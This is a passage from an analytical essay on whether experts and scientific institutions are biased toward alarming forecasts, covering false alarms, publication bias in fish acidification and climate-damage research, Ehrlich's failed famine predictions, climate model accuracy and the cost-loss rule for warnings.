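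If officials are punished for reassuring the public only when a disaster follows, they have a reason to overstate danger. The threat of punishment could also make experts unwilling to advise at all, since even the six whom the courts cleared spent years under prosecution. An expert who refuses to join a risk commission avoids blame for both false alarms and false reassurance.

### How many false alarms are too many?

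The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in 2026, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that people should expect false alarms from a good lookout. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, it is worth raising up to ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. She points out that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people are now accused of crying wolf when they give an honest warning that comes to nothing. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She didn't know of any who had, but thought that rushing to say so implied that even one false alarm would have been shameful.

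One reader replied that false alarms also burden the neighbours. A lost flock may be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as a false alarm, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours as a run up the hill. If he calls whenever he thinks there is a 5% chance of a wolf, they will run up the hill twenty times for each flock they save, which is twice as many runs as the flock is worth to them. They will sensibly stop coming, even when he is nearly certain.

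False alarms can frighten people as well as make them evacuate needlessly. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a morning in July 2020 when a siren in Carnation, Washington, wrongly signalled that the dam above the town had failed. One resident stood at the end of her driveway and waited for a wall of water.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, known as the cry-wolf effect. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, cites survey evidence that people who think a warning system is inaccurate trust it less, but it also cites several studies that treat the cry-wolf effect as a myth.

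Grace and her critic could both get what they want if the shepherd said how sure he was. The neighbours could then ignore a 5% warning and run for a 50% one. Research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn supports this. People were more likely to trust and obey warnings of snow and icy roads that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). For catastrophes, though, experts and the people they warn may still disagree about what to do at 5%, because those who would pay for the precautions are often not those in most danger.

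### Who is rewarded and who is blamed

Boyer and Parren found that people thought a writer more competent for mentioning leeches, while Caviola and colleagues found that people feared blame for warning of a virus. The two findings are compatible. Readers could heed the leech warning with almost no effort or expense, and they never learned whether it was true. Acting on the virus warning would cost $10 billion, and within three years everyone would know whether the virus had come. Experts may gain credit when they give a warning and be blamed later if the predicted event has not happened by the deadline.

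If so, the forecast's time horizon matters a great deal. The storm, virus and AI scenarios all ran for five years or less. An expert who warns of a catastrophe by 2100 can get credit now and will probably have retired before anyone can call it a false alarm. A warning with no date is even safer for the expert, as another of Grace's readers noticed. An experiment that varied the deadline and the cost of precautions would show whether experts fear blame less when the deadline is further away.

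Experts also answer to several audiences. Television producers may want drama, while colleagues working on the same assessment report disapprove of it. A field can therefore produce overstated interviews and understated reports in the same year, and critics on each side can find examples of the bias they expect. Experts who appear in public may also be an unusual group. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, every scientist and communicator interviewed described or suspected cases of colleagues censoring themselves, and some thought the most visible scientists were those who could put up with hostility. This could bias public estimates in either direction, since hostility can silence people who think a danger is small as well as people who think it is large.

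Experts may become more cautious as their reputations grow. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an eminent adviser whose reputation suffers more from a failure than it gains from a success, so she takes fewer risks than a newcomer. The result depends on that assumption, and the paper includes a counterexample in which eminence makes advisers bolder. The risky position can be either to warn or to reassure, depending on whether other experts are calm or alarmed.

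The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) that reputation can keep scientists from listening to mavericks even when the stakes are high. In *Big bang, low bar*, he objects to a *Nature* editorial that called warnings about advanced AI "fearmongering" and suggested that they suited technology companies, which can also profit from public calm. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had raised those concerns, had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, an honour few mavericks receive. Once a warning has such eminent supporters, people are probably punished less for repeating it, and those punished most would have been people who gave the same warning earlier and whom few remember.

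## Do research funding and publication favour alarming findings?

Even an expert who ignores every reward for alarm has to rely on published research, which funders and journals influence. Suppose a danger would cost a country 20% of its income, and twenty honest teams estimate that cost. By chance, ten arrive at 10% and ten at 30%. If journals accept only the higher estimates, an expert who reads every published paper will conclude that the cost is 30%. This is publication bias, which exists whenever a study's chance of being published depends on what it found. Simon accused funders of a similar preference for bad news. Researchers have tested parts of the charges against journals and funders in environmental and climate science.

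### Fish in acidified seawater

The sea absorbs some of the carbon dioxide that people emit, which makes seawater more acidic. In 2009 and 2010, three papers in prestigious journals reported that acidified seawater badly disrupted the behaviour of young reef fish. In one of them, fish in normal seawater spent 0% of their time in water that smelled of a predator, compared with 100% for fish in acidified seawater. The findings made headlines and reached the White House, and funders spent millions of dollars on follow-up research.

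In *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect" in the impacts of ocean acidification* (2022), Clements, Sundin and colleagues combined 91 studies of the question published over the following decade. They measured each effect as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the acidified group's average and the normal group's. On this scale, 0 means no difference, 0.4 is the difference between 12% and 18%, and 3.3 is the difference between 3% and 85%. The average size of the effects fell from above 5 in 2009–10 to below 0.5 after 2015. Scientists call it a decline effect when the first studies of a phenomenon report large effects and later ones report much smaller effects. Clements and colleagues say "early inflation effect" would be an equally good name, since the early results are the ones in error.

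The team first looked for a biological explanation for the decline. Later researchers might have studied cold-water fish, which may tolerate acidity better, or behaviours that don't depend on smell, or fish past the sensitive larval stage. But the decline persisted when the team analysed only warm-water species, only smell-related behaviours or only larvae.

They then looked for signs of bias. Large effects are more likely to appear by chance in small samples, just as ten coin tosses will give eight or more heads about once in eighteen tries, while a hundred tosses will practically never give eighty or more. Of the 15 studies with an average effect above 1, 13 had used fewer than 30 fish per group. The largest effects also tended to appear in the most cited journals, and those papers were cited more than papers with small effects.

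The team acknowledged that luck and selective publication cannot fully explain the decline. At the editors' request, they removed the 41 studies co-authored by Philip Munday or Danielle Dixson, two lead investigators of the original papers. The remaining studies showed no decline between 2012 and 2019. But every paper before 2012 came from those two investigators, so nobody knows what other laboratories would have found in the years when the effects were largest.

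Munday (2022), in *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect*, argued that the decline looked so steep because of how Clements and colleagues had handled zeros. The logarithm of a ratio containing zero is undefined, so they had replaced averages of 0% with 0.0001%. This gives a contrast between 0% and 100% a score of 13.8, compared with 6.9 if the replacement is 0.1% and 4.6 if it is 1%. Munday used 0.1%, corrected some data and added missing studies. His average score for 2009–10 was below 3, and later averages declined more gently and stayed well above zero. He found a decline unsurprising because later researchers had tested less sensitive species and behaviours and used different methods.

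Munday was right that the choice of replacement matters a great deal, but his own figures still show an unusual decline. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme original data yield extreme decline effects*, calculated that only 3 of 466 other ecological meta-analyses had a stronger decline. They also argued that the zeros were themselves suspicious, because animals rarely all behave identically. When they simulated the experiments using behaviour from videos made in Munday's laboratory, they found that variation as small as the early papers had reported was highly improbable.

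The University of Delaware accepted a panel's conclusion that Dixson had fabricated and falsified data in three papers, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Ecologist accused of fabricating data in ocean acidification study*. *Science* retracted one of them in 2022. Dixson denied the accusations. Times Higher Education's *‘It is all explainable,’ says scholar accused of data fabrication* reports that a faculty committee unanimously opposed her dismissal and that another journal judged the evidence of fabrication too weak in a paper it had published. In 2026 *Ecology Letters* retracted the paper reporting the 0% and 100% results. Its notice, *RETRACTION* (2026), lists repeated blocks of data and missing data, which the authors attributed to careless handling, not fabrication.

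These problems make the fish studies poor evidence that journals prefer alarm. If the early data were wrong, the decline would have occurred even if journals had published every study they received. Clements and colleagues also ignored the direction of each effect, because a change in behaviour can help a fish in one way and harm it in another. Their comparison of journals therefore shows a preference for large effects, which may or may not be alarming. They cite a similar pattern in research on land plants, which usually grow faster with extra carbon dioxide. A journal that favoured only bad news would have less reason to prefer large effects there.

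Prestigious journals do publish reassuring results when they contradict a famous claim. In 2020 *Nature* published a large attempt to repeat experiments that had found that ocean acidification alters fish behaviour, and the results cast doubt on them. OA-ICC's *Analysis challenges slew of studies claiming ocean acidification alters fish behavior* (2020) quotes an outside biologist calling the work "exceptionally thorough" and reports Munday's objection that the methods differed too much from the originals. A further study from the same 2016 field season, of 74 damselfish, found that acidification had no effect on individual behaviour or on the fish's vulnerability to predators. Roche (2026), in *Bold fish get eaten, but ocean acidification is not to blame*, writes that it appeared "better late than never". The ten-year delay would fit with results of no effect being hard to publish or dull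 to write up, though papers are also delayed for other reasons.

The correction may also go too far. Esbaugh (2023), in *Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research*, argues that an effect can shrink without becoming negligible, and that what biologists know about the mechanism justifies further research.

### Beyond the fish

The fish studies are an extreme case, so we can infer little from them about environmental research in general. The comparison with 466 other meta-analyses comes from *Decline effects are rare in ecology*. But Clements and colleagues cite a recent analysis that found publication bias in field studies of global environmental change, many of which were too small and overestimated the effects.

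In *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science* (2017), Harlos, Edgell and Hollander tested 1,154 experimental results from 120 climate research articles for publication bias. Small studies that found no effect were not scarcer than chance predicts, as they should have been if journals or authors were suppressing such results. But the effects reported in abstracts were larger than those in the body of the same articles, and this gap was widest in the most prestigious journals. A journalist or official who reads only abstracts would therefore get an exaggerated impression from an unbiased set of studies. The test covered experiments, not the projections of future damage on which most forecasts of climate catastrophe rest.

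### Patrick Brown's wildfire paper

Statistical tests can't detect what researchers leave out because they expect editors to dislike it. In September 2023, the climate scientist Patrick Brown wrote in The Free Press that he had left "the full truth" out of a paper he had published in *Nature* six days earlier. The paper found that warming had raised the expected frequency of extreme daily wildfire growth in California by 25%. Brown said he knew not to quantify causes other than climate change, because doing so would "dilute the story" that *Nature* and *Science* wanted to tell (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Scientist Manipulated Climate Data. Conservative Media Celebrated*).

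*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, called the accusation false. She told E&E News that the journal's reviewers had pointed out the missing variables before publication and that Brown had argued against including them. Lloyd Parry (2023), in *Scientist shocks peers by 'tailoring' climate study*, reported that Brown's essay surprised at least one co-author, Steven Davis. Davis said nobody knew whether a different paper would have been rejected, and that Brown had little evidence of bias among editors and reviewers.

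Davis's objection is a good one. Brown predicted what editors wanted without having had a fuller paper rejected, and the reviewers' comments suggest that he may have been wrong. His confession could still reveal a bias, because authors who believe that editors want a simple story will write simple stories even if editors don't want them. One author's account can't show how common that belief is. A better test would be to send editors two versions of the same manuscript, identical except that one also reports how much other causes, such as forest management, contributed.

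The omission did not make the 25% figure wrong, either. The paper estimated the effect of warming on fires, and it could mislead only readers who assumed that warming was the main cause of California's fires or the best one to tackle. Simon's evidence similarly suggests that funding affected the questions population researchers asked more than the answers they reached.

Brown's accusation also brought him rewards. Within hours of publishing it, he had an invitation to appear on Fox News, according to Grist (2024). He also worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which often criticises alarm about the environment. Neither fact shows that he was wrong, just as incentives to raise alarm don't show that scientists who issue warnings are wrong.

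### The retracted estimate of climate damages

Another *Nature* paper had more influence on policy. It was published in April 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. They measured how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in regions within countries, and projected those effects forward. They estimated that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, or about 38 trillion dollars a year by 2049. For 2100 they estimated a 62% loss of global output, roughly three times as high as similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

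The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, used the paper to calculate losses in its climate scenarios (NGFS 2025). Banks and regulators use these scenarios to test how well the financial system would cope. Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the paper, writes in an article for the American think tank AEI that the US Congressional Budget Office, the OECD, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility have also used it.

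*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. The first traced much of the 2100 estimate to faulty data for Uzbekistan. The country's figures for 1995–1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so Uzbekistan's economy appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000, and the statistical model treated the jump as an effect of the weather. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%.

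The second critique, by Christof Schötz, was that the paper understated its uncertainty. It had treated neighbouring provinces as nearly independent, but a hot year that coincides with a recession in twenty of them is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Schötz argued that the results were not statistically significant after correcting for this.

The researchers accepted most of the criticism and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Their revised mid-century estimate, not yet peer-reviewed, was a loss of 17% instead of 19%. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, according to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). They also changed their statistical model when they corrected the Uzbek figures, so the small change in the central estimate does not show that the error was harmless. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still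 ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

In *A Climate-Related Financial Risk Boondoggle* (Breakthrough Institute, 2025), Jessica Weinkle, who studies conflicts of interest in climate research, blames incentives. She notes that ClimateWorks, a foundation that supports action on climate change, gave PIK money to update the central banks' scenarios, and she accuses *Nature* of resisting its reviewers' warnings. PIK replies that its own budget paid for most of the research time and that the paper disclosed all outside funding.

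Even if Weinkle is right about the money, nobody has shown that it caused a wrong exchange rate in Uzbekistan. An incentive could have had a less direct effect, because researchers who expect a large loss, or would welcome one, may not look hard for mistakes when they find it. A figure three times the usual size should have been checked carefully. But researchers with no stake in the result may also fail to look hard for mistakes if they are pleased to have found something new. A journal that likes surprising results will also publish more than its share of papers in which an honest error produced the surprise.

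One way to tell these explanations apart would be to go through all the corrected and retracted papers in climate science and count how many errors exaggerated the harm and how many understated it. The count would include the drought paper covered in Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026), whichever direction its errors went. A lopsided count would need careful interpretation, because opponents of climate policy presumably check high estimates more thoroughly than low ones.

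Some of the damages paper's critics came from within the field, which is evidence against the idea that researchers protect alarming findings. One critic, Solomon Hsiang, had co-written a well-known 2015 study that also found large losses from warming, and Schötz works at PIK. A bank lobby group also objected, arguing that the method of adding up effects over several years exaggerated the damage. Banks have a stake in this, because higher estimates could lead regulators to make them hold more capital.

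*Climate economics isn't broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, defends the field by saying that its own estimates, made from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude. That is a loose standard when the dispute is over a factor of three. It also points out that most such estimates leave out tipping points, abrupt changes in the climate that could make the losses much larger.

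### The highest emissions scenario

Weinkle also objects that the damages paper used an outdated emissions scenario. To project the climate of 2100, modellers must assume how much carbon dioxide people will emit. RCP8.5 is the highest of the standard scenarios from the early 2010s, and is named after the extra heating it produces by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. It assumes the world will burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century.

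Pielke and Justin Ritchie argued in *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021) that researchers had misused RCP8.5 by presenting it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without new climate policies. They said the energy system was already departing from that path, so studies based on it presented an improbable future as the expected one. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy had defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), finding that total emissions between 2005 and 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's and that it was the best match for current and stated policies up to the middle of the century.

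The two sides were partly answering different questions. Warming at any date depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide emitted by then, and the scenarios differ much less in 2040 than in 2100. A study of flood risk over the next twenty years therefore loses little accuracy by using RCP8.5. A forecast for 2100 that presents RCP8.5 as the likely outcome has alarmist bias if the evidence makes such emissions improbable. Presenting it as a worst case is closer to a warning, which a town planning a sea wall may reasonably want.

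In testimony to the US Senate, Weinkle attributed the use of implausible scenarios to conflicts of interest among researchers, advocacy groups and the financial industry. Modellers also have practical reasons to choose a high scenario such as RCP8.5. Strong heating makes the effects of climate change easier to distinguish from ordinary weather variation, and a widely used scenario makes new results comparable with old ones. Either reason would keep RCP8.5 in use even if nobody wanted to frighten the public, but neither justifies calling it business as usual.

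Modellers have since lowered the top of the emissions range in the scenarios for CMIP7, the newest generation of climate models. They judged emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. The correction came more than a decade after RCP8.5 came into use, and thousands of studies based on that scenario remain in the literature.

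### Whether grants reward alarm

Critics often make the simpler charge that climate scientists predict disaster because it attracts grants. According to a reply on the environmental news site Grist, scientists who wanted money would stress how little they knew. The IPCC reports instead describe scientists' understanding of climate change as quite good, which gives governments little reason to pay for more research. Scientists also could not easily keep up a shared pretence, because each would gain more by exposing the others. In Grist's hypothetical example, two scientists who exaggerate together might each raise their funding by 20%, while one who proves the other's work worthless could take all of the other's funding and gain 100%.

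The first half of this reply does not address the more plausible version of the charge. A field that is certain a danger exists but uncertain how bad it will be is probably easier to fund than one with complete knowledge or complete ignorance of the danger. The second half has some support from the fish studies and the damages paper, since rival scientists exposed the errors in both. But it overstates how much scientists gain from exposing errors. Sandra Binning, one of the ecologists who tried to replicate the fish findings, remembers that period as "very, very difficult", according to Retraction Watch's *Third retraction for former marine ecologist could ‘reopen wounds’* (2026). Clements and colleagues estimate that the field took ten years to reach realistic effects.

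The closest thing to a measurement is a study of hurricane research, which Weinkle describes in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research*. She and her co-authors examined 82 papers from 1994 to 2023 on whether climate change affects hurricanes' physical characteristics. Papers with funding from non-governmental organisations were more likely to report that it does. None of the 331 authors disclosed a conflict of interest. Some or most may have had none to disclose, though The Western Journal, a conservative news site, presented all 331 as hiding their conflicts.

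The link with funding could arise because an organisation influenced the results, chose scientists who already expected them, or paid for work on the kinds of storm, or the more recent data, where an effect is easiest to see. The study did not test whether scientists who report alarming findings win more grants, because it compared published papers, not applications. It also did not examine how government agencies choose among applicants, which matters more because governments fund most climate research.

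Grant-makers could use their existing records to test whether funding favours alarming findings. They could compare how often scientists won their next grant after a project that found more harm than expected with how often scientists of similar standing did after one that found less. Until someone does this, the evidence consists mostly of single cases, including Hansen's loss of promised funding after a paper that warned of warming.

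Commercial pressure does not necessarily favour alarming findings. A company that sells climate risk ratings might want higher risk estimates, while one that sells investments in coastal property might want lower ones. Weinkle quotes Ben Caldecott, who directs a sustainable finance group at Oxford, as saying he has heard stories of financial firms and data providers trying to change or block research to protect their products. These stories are second-hand, and he does not say in the quotation whether the firms wanted higher or lower estimates.

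### Accepting studies before the results exist

Clements and colleagues recommend that journals adopt registered reports, in which researchers submit their question and methods for review before they collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish whatever the researchers find, provided they follow the plan. Neither the researchers nor the journal can favour an alarming result, because nobody knows the result when the journal decides.

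Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The gap probably overstates the effect of the format, because researchers chose which format to use. Many of the registered reports were replications, which people often undertake because they doubt the original finding. But even among the reports that tested new ideas, only half got a positive result. Ordinary papers could reach 96% without bias only if researchers were remarkably good at guessing which ideas were right, so some of the excess must come from selective publication or flexible analysis. The comparison covers positive results in psychology, and a positive result can be good news. Registered reports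 would probably reduce publication bias, including any that favours alarm, but the comparison doesn't show that such a bias exists in climate research.

Registration suits experiments better than projections. A team can register a damselfish experiment before collecting any data, but economists who estimate climate damages work with existing growth figures, so they could try several models before registering one. Clements and colleagues also warn that the format does not protect against poor data. For behavioural experiments they recommend at least 30 animals per group, observers who don't know which animals received the treatment, and video recordings that others can check. They also caution editors that scientists who published the first strong effects may be biased reviewers of later work.

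Open data helps with both kinds of research. Munday found several mistakes in the fish meta-analysis because Clements and colleagues had published their data. They thanked him for finding the mistakes but rejected his conclusion. Such openness is rare in climate risk research. *Scientists Recommend Steps to Strengthen Transparency of Climate Risk Research* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study in which only 4% of 258 highly cited papers from 2021 and 2022 passed the test for sharing their materials.

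Weinkle's preferred remedy is for journals to require fuller disclosure of interests. This would let researchers measure the link between funding and findings across many papers. It is less useful for judging a single paper, because a declared interest gives readers a reason to check the work but doesn't identify any errors. The damages paper listed its outside funding, but its critics found the error by removing one country at a time from the data.

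## What do failed predictions of catastrophe show?

Specialists took more than a year to publish the error in the Uzbek figures, but anyone can check a prediction of disaster once its date has passed. Critics of expert alarm have collected many failed predictions, and Ehrlich's are the best known.

### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich (1968) made unusually checkable forecasts in *The Population Bomb*. In the 1971 revised edition, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, which he called "a mere handful" compared with the numbers who would be starving by the end of the century. He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. His dates had already moved a little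 since a 1967 article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), in which he put the famines between 1970 and 1985.

Several million people did die in famines in those two decades, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia among other places. If starving means dying in a famine, Ehrlich's figure was tens of times too high. A defender could define starvation more loosely, since Ehrlich noted that starving people usually die of some disease as they weaken. He cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people would starve in a single year around the time he was writing. By that count, at least 200 million would starve in twenty years without the rate getting any worse. But his forecast about the death rate doesn't depend on how starvation is defined, and it failed too. The world's death rate fell from about 12 per thousand people in 1970 to under 10 in 1990.

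A failed forecast shows alarmist bias only if the evidence at the time did not support it. In Ehrlich's case, the best evidence against his forecast comes from his own book. He reported that food per person had fallen by 2% in 1966 but had almost recovered in 1967, and that rich countries had grown more grain in 1968 than they could sell. He also described the new wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution, and wrote that it was too soon to evaluate their potential. Without knowing how much the new crops would yield, he could not be sure that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did. The evidence might have justified a substantial probability of mass famine, but Ehrlich wrote as if it were certain.

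Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). The Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* reports a late conversation in which he said he would now give parts of *The Population Bomb* "different emphasis", and that a scientist who still believed exactly the same things after fifty years must work in a dull field. In a 2009 essay, he and his wife Anne had argued that the book was too optimistic. Neither reply addresses the forecast, which got a number and a date wrong. Some of his colleagues were no more direct. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complains that a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that November gave the book one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

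Other population forecasts of the period failed without predicting famine. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, describes a paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who assumed that people would keep finding enough food and that the population would therefore accelerate towards infinity. Their formula was close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 13, 2026. It gives just under 7 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and about 26 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Ehrlich's figures also overshoot. If the population had kept doubling every 35 years, as it was doing when he wrote, it would now be nearly 11 billion instead of 8.3 billion. He offered this as an illustration and did not expect it to happen, but he wrote that there was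 no sign of poor countries moving to smaller families. People commonly extend a current trend too far, even without any reward for alarm.

### Forty-eight expired apocalypses

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates, and all 48 had failed, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a university press release about the work.

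The choice of subject guaranteed the 100% failure rate. As Rode points out, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails, because nobody would be left to record a success. The failures still count heavily against anyone who claimed to be certain, since a single miss refutes a forecast of 100%. About 43% of the 79 predictions in the collection did not mention uncertainty. The collection also includes Ehrlich's claim that environmental collapse was a near certainty.

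Many of these predictions were not scientific estimates. Prince Charles, now the British king, warned repeatedly of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and when one deadline passed he set another. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. The collection is therefore better evidence about what the public hears than about what climate scientists believe. Predictions that left out uncertainty also had more web search results, which suggests a selection effect. Fame could explain part of this, because famous people's remarks get more coverage regardless of wording.

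A warning like Prince Charles's is also hard to prove wrong. If someone says in 2009 that the world has eight years to avoid collapse, the eight years are a deadline for action, and the collapse could come decades later. Finding no collapse in 2017 therefore doesn't test the claim. But a speaker who then announces a new deadline is admitting that the old one meant little.

Predictions made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. Fischbeck and Rode take this as a sign that the apocalypse is always about twenty years off. The average time remaining should have shrunk if all the forecasters had been tracking one approaching event, but they had different events in mind, and only 11 of the predictions came from before 2000. At least 37 of the 48 expired predictions therefore came later and had deadlines of about twenty years or less. Predictions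 from the same period with longer deadlines were still open. Any collection of expired forecasts will contain too many with the shortest deadlines, which are probably among the least careful.

### The record of climate models

Climate scientists did much better when they projected temperatures. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming measured after each was published, usually up to 2017. The projections came from early papers that had projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them, and from the main projections in the IPCC's first three reports. Ten matched the observations within the margin of error, four had projected too much warming and three too little.

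A temperature projection can miss because the model misjudges how the climate responds to extra heating, or because its authors misjudge how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Only the first is a mistake about physics. The researchers separated the two by dividing each projection's warming by its increase in heating, and multiplying by the heating that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause:

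implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF.

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF the change in heating from human causes and F₂ₓ the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. The middle scenario that Hansen's team published in 1988 and called perhaps the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error arose because heating grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality. The amount the model warmed for a given increase in heating was consistent with observations.

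Some of the accuracy was luck. Several models from the early 1970s responded somewhat too strongly to carbon dioxide but left out every other influence on the climate, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Most of the projections also overestimated future carbon dioxide, which pushes projected warming too high. Overall, the researchers found no systematic tendency to project too much warming or too little. Schneider, whom Simon accused of encouraging scary scenarios, co-wrote two of the inaccurate projections, one from 1971 that showed too little warming and one from 1981 that showed too much.

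The evaluators had an interest in the result, since one of them worked at the NASA institute that had produced several of the projections. They published their code and data, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation. Specialists have also criticised the opposite accusation, that climate scientists have underestimated the problem for decades. According to Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, scientists who reviewed one such article found that it misrepresented what researchers had known in the past and ignored many accurate predictions.

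These results fit with Rode and Fischbeck's. Fischbeck said that much of the underlying climate science is solid, but that problems often arise when people jump from a climate event to its consequences. Forecasting that cities will flood, for example, requires assumptions about sea defenses as well as the physics of sea level rise. Accurate temperature projections therefore do not show that forecasts of social collapse are reliable.

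### Warnings that should usually fail

Some failed predictions were warnings, which can be sound even when the danger is unlikely, as in the example of the town and its levee. Suppose a disaster has probability p, and precautions costing C would prevent a loss of L. Someone who prepares pays C, while someone who doesn't loses pL on average. Preparing is therefore cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C/L, which meteorologists call the cost-loss rule. Palmer and Richardson give an example in *Decisions, decisions…!* in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss, so a user of weather forecasts should take them whenever the probability is above 10%. If precautions cost only a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold is 2%, and a warning given at that threshold will fail 49 times in 50.

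The villagers in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* call the boy an alarmist when he warns of a 5% chance of a wolf and none appears, but it takes many failed warnings to discredit an estimate of a small risk. The table shows how likely twenty independent warnings are to all fail if the stated probability is correct, and how many must fail in a row before the chance of that happening drops below 5%.

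| Stated probability | Chance that all twenty fail | Failures in a row before the chance is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 50% | about one in a million | 5 |

Twenty failed predictions nearly refute a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance, but are only weak evidence against one who gave each a 2% chance. Someone who initially thought the 2% estimate and no danger at all were equally likely to be right would still give the 2% estimate a 40% chance after twenty failures. If each of the 48 expired climate predictions had a 2% chance of coming true, and they were independent, there would be a 38% chance that all of them failed. They were not independent, because they all concerned one planet over the same few decades, and repeated failures of the same forecast provide little more evidence than one.

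Anyone can use this argument to excuse a failed forecast. A forecaster whose disaster never arrived can claim that she meant only a 2% chance, and nobody can contradict her if she never stated a probability. Ehrlich can't use it, because he left no room for doubt. Forecasters still have to estimate the probability carefully, because if the loss is large enough, C/L becomes so small that almost any guess will exceed it. The decision then depends on whether there is good evidence for a tiny probability.

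C also has to include the harm that precautions do. Ehrlich urged compulsory birth control if voluntary methods failed. Demsas writes that he supported coercive sterilisation in India, where the government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977 and sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) also says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. India had run a family planning programme since the 1950s, so it is hard to know how much difference he made. But anyone who was sure that hundreds of millions would otherwise starve could regard forced sterilisation as the lesser harm.

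People may also stop listening to warnings long before the number of false alarms justifies it. Mackie (2023), in a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was a false alarm, but that over time they act less on warnings of hazards with many false alarms.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

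A forecast can also fail because people believed it. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts, and a warning has a two-thirds chance of leading to action that prevents it. The disaster will then happen only 20% of the time, so a forecaster who honestly says 60% will appear to overstate the risk threefold.

The ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, is the strongest example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production and later banned it almost entirely, and the layer has begun to recover. There is good reason to believe the warning made the difference, because scientists understood the chemistry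 and had measured the damage before governments acted. A later simulation by a team led by NASA scientists found that the world would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065 if it had never regulated CFCs.

The year-2000 computer bug is a weaker case. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted failures of power, banking and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The bug was real, and programmers found and fixed many instances of it. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems, which suggests that the worst predictions would have been wrong anyway. However, those countries depended less on old custom-written programs and benefited from repairs that software companies had made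 for customers elsewhere. Nobody can simulate an economy with unrepaired software the way scientists can simulate an unprotected ozone layer, so it remains unclear how much disaster the repairs prevented.

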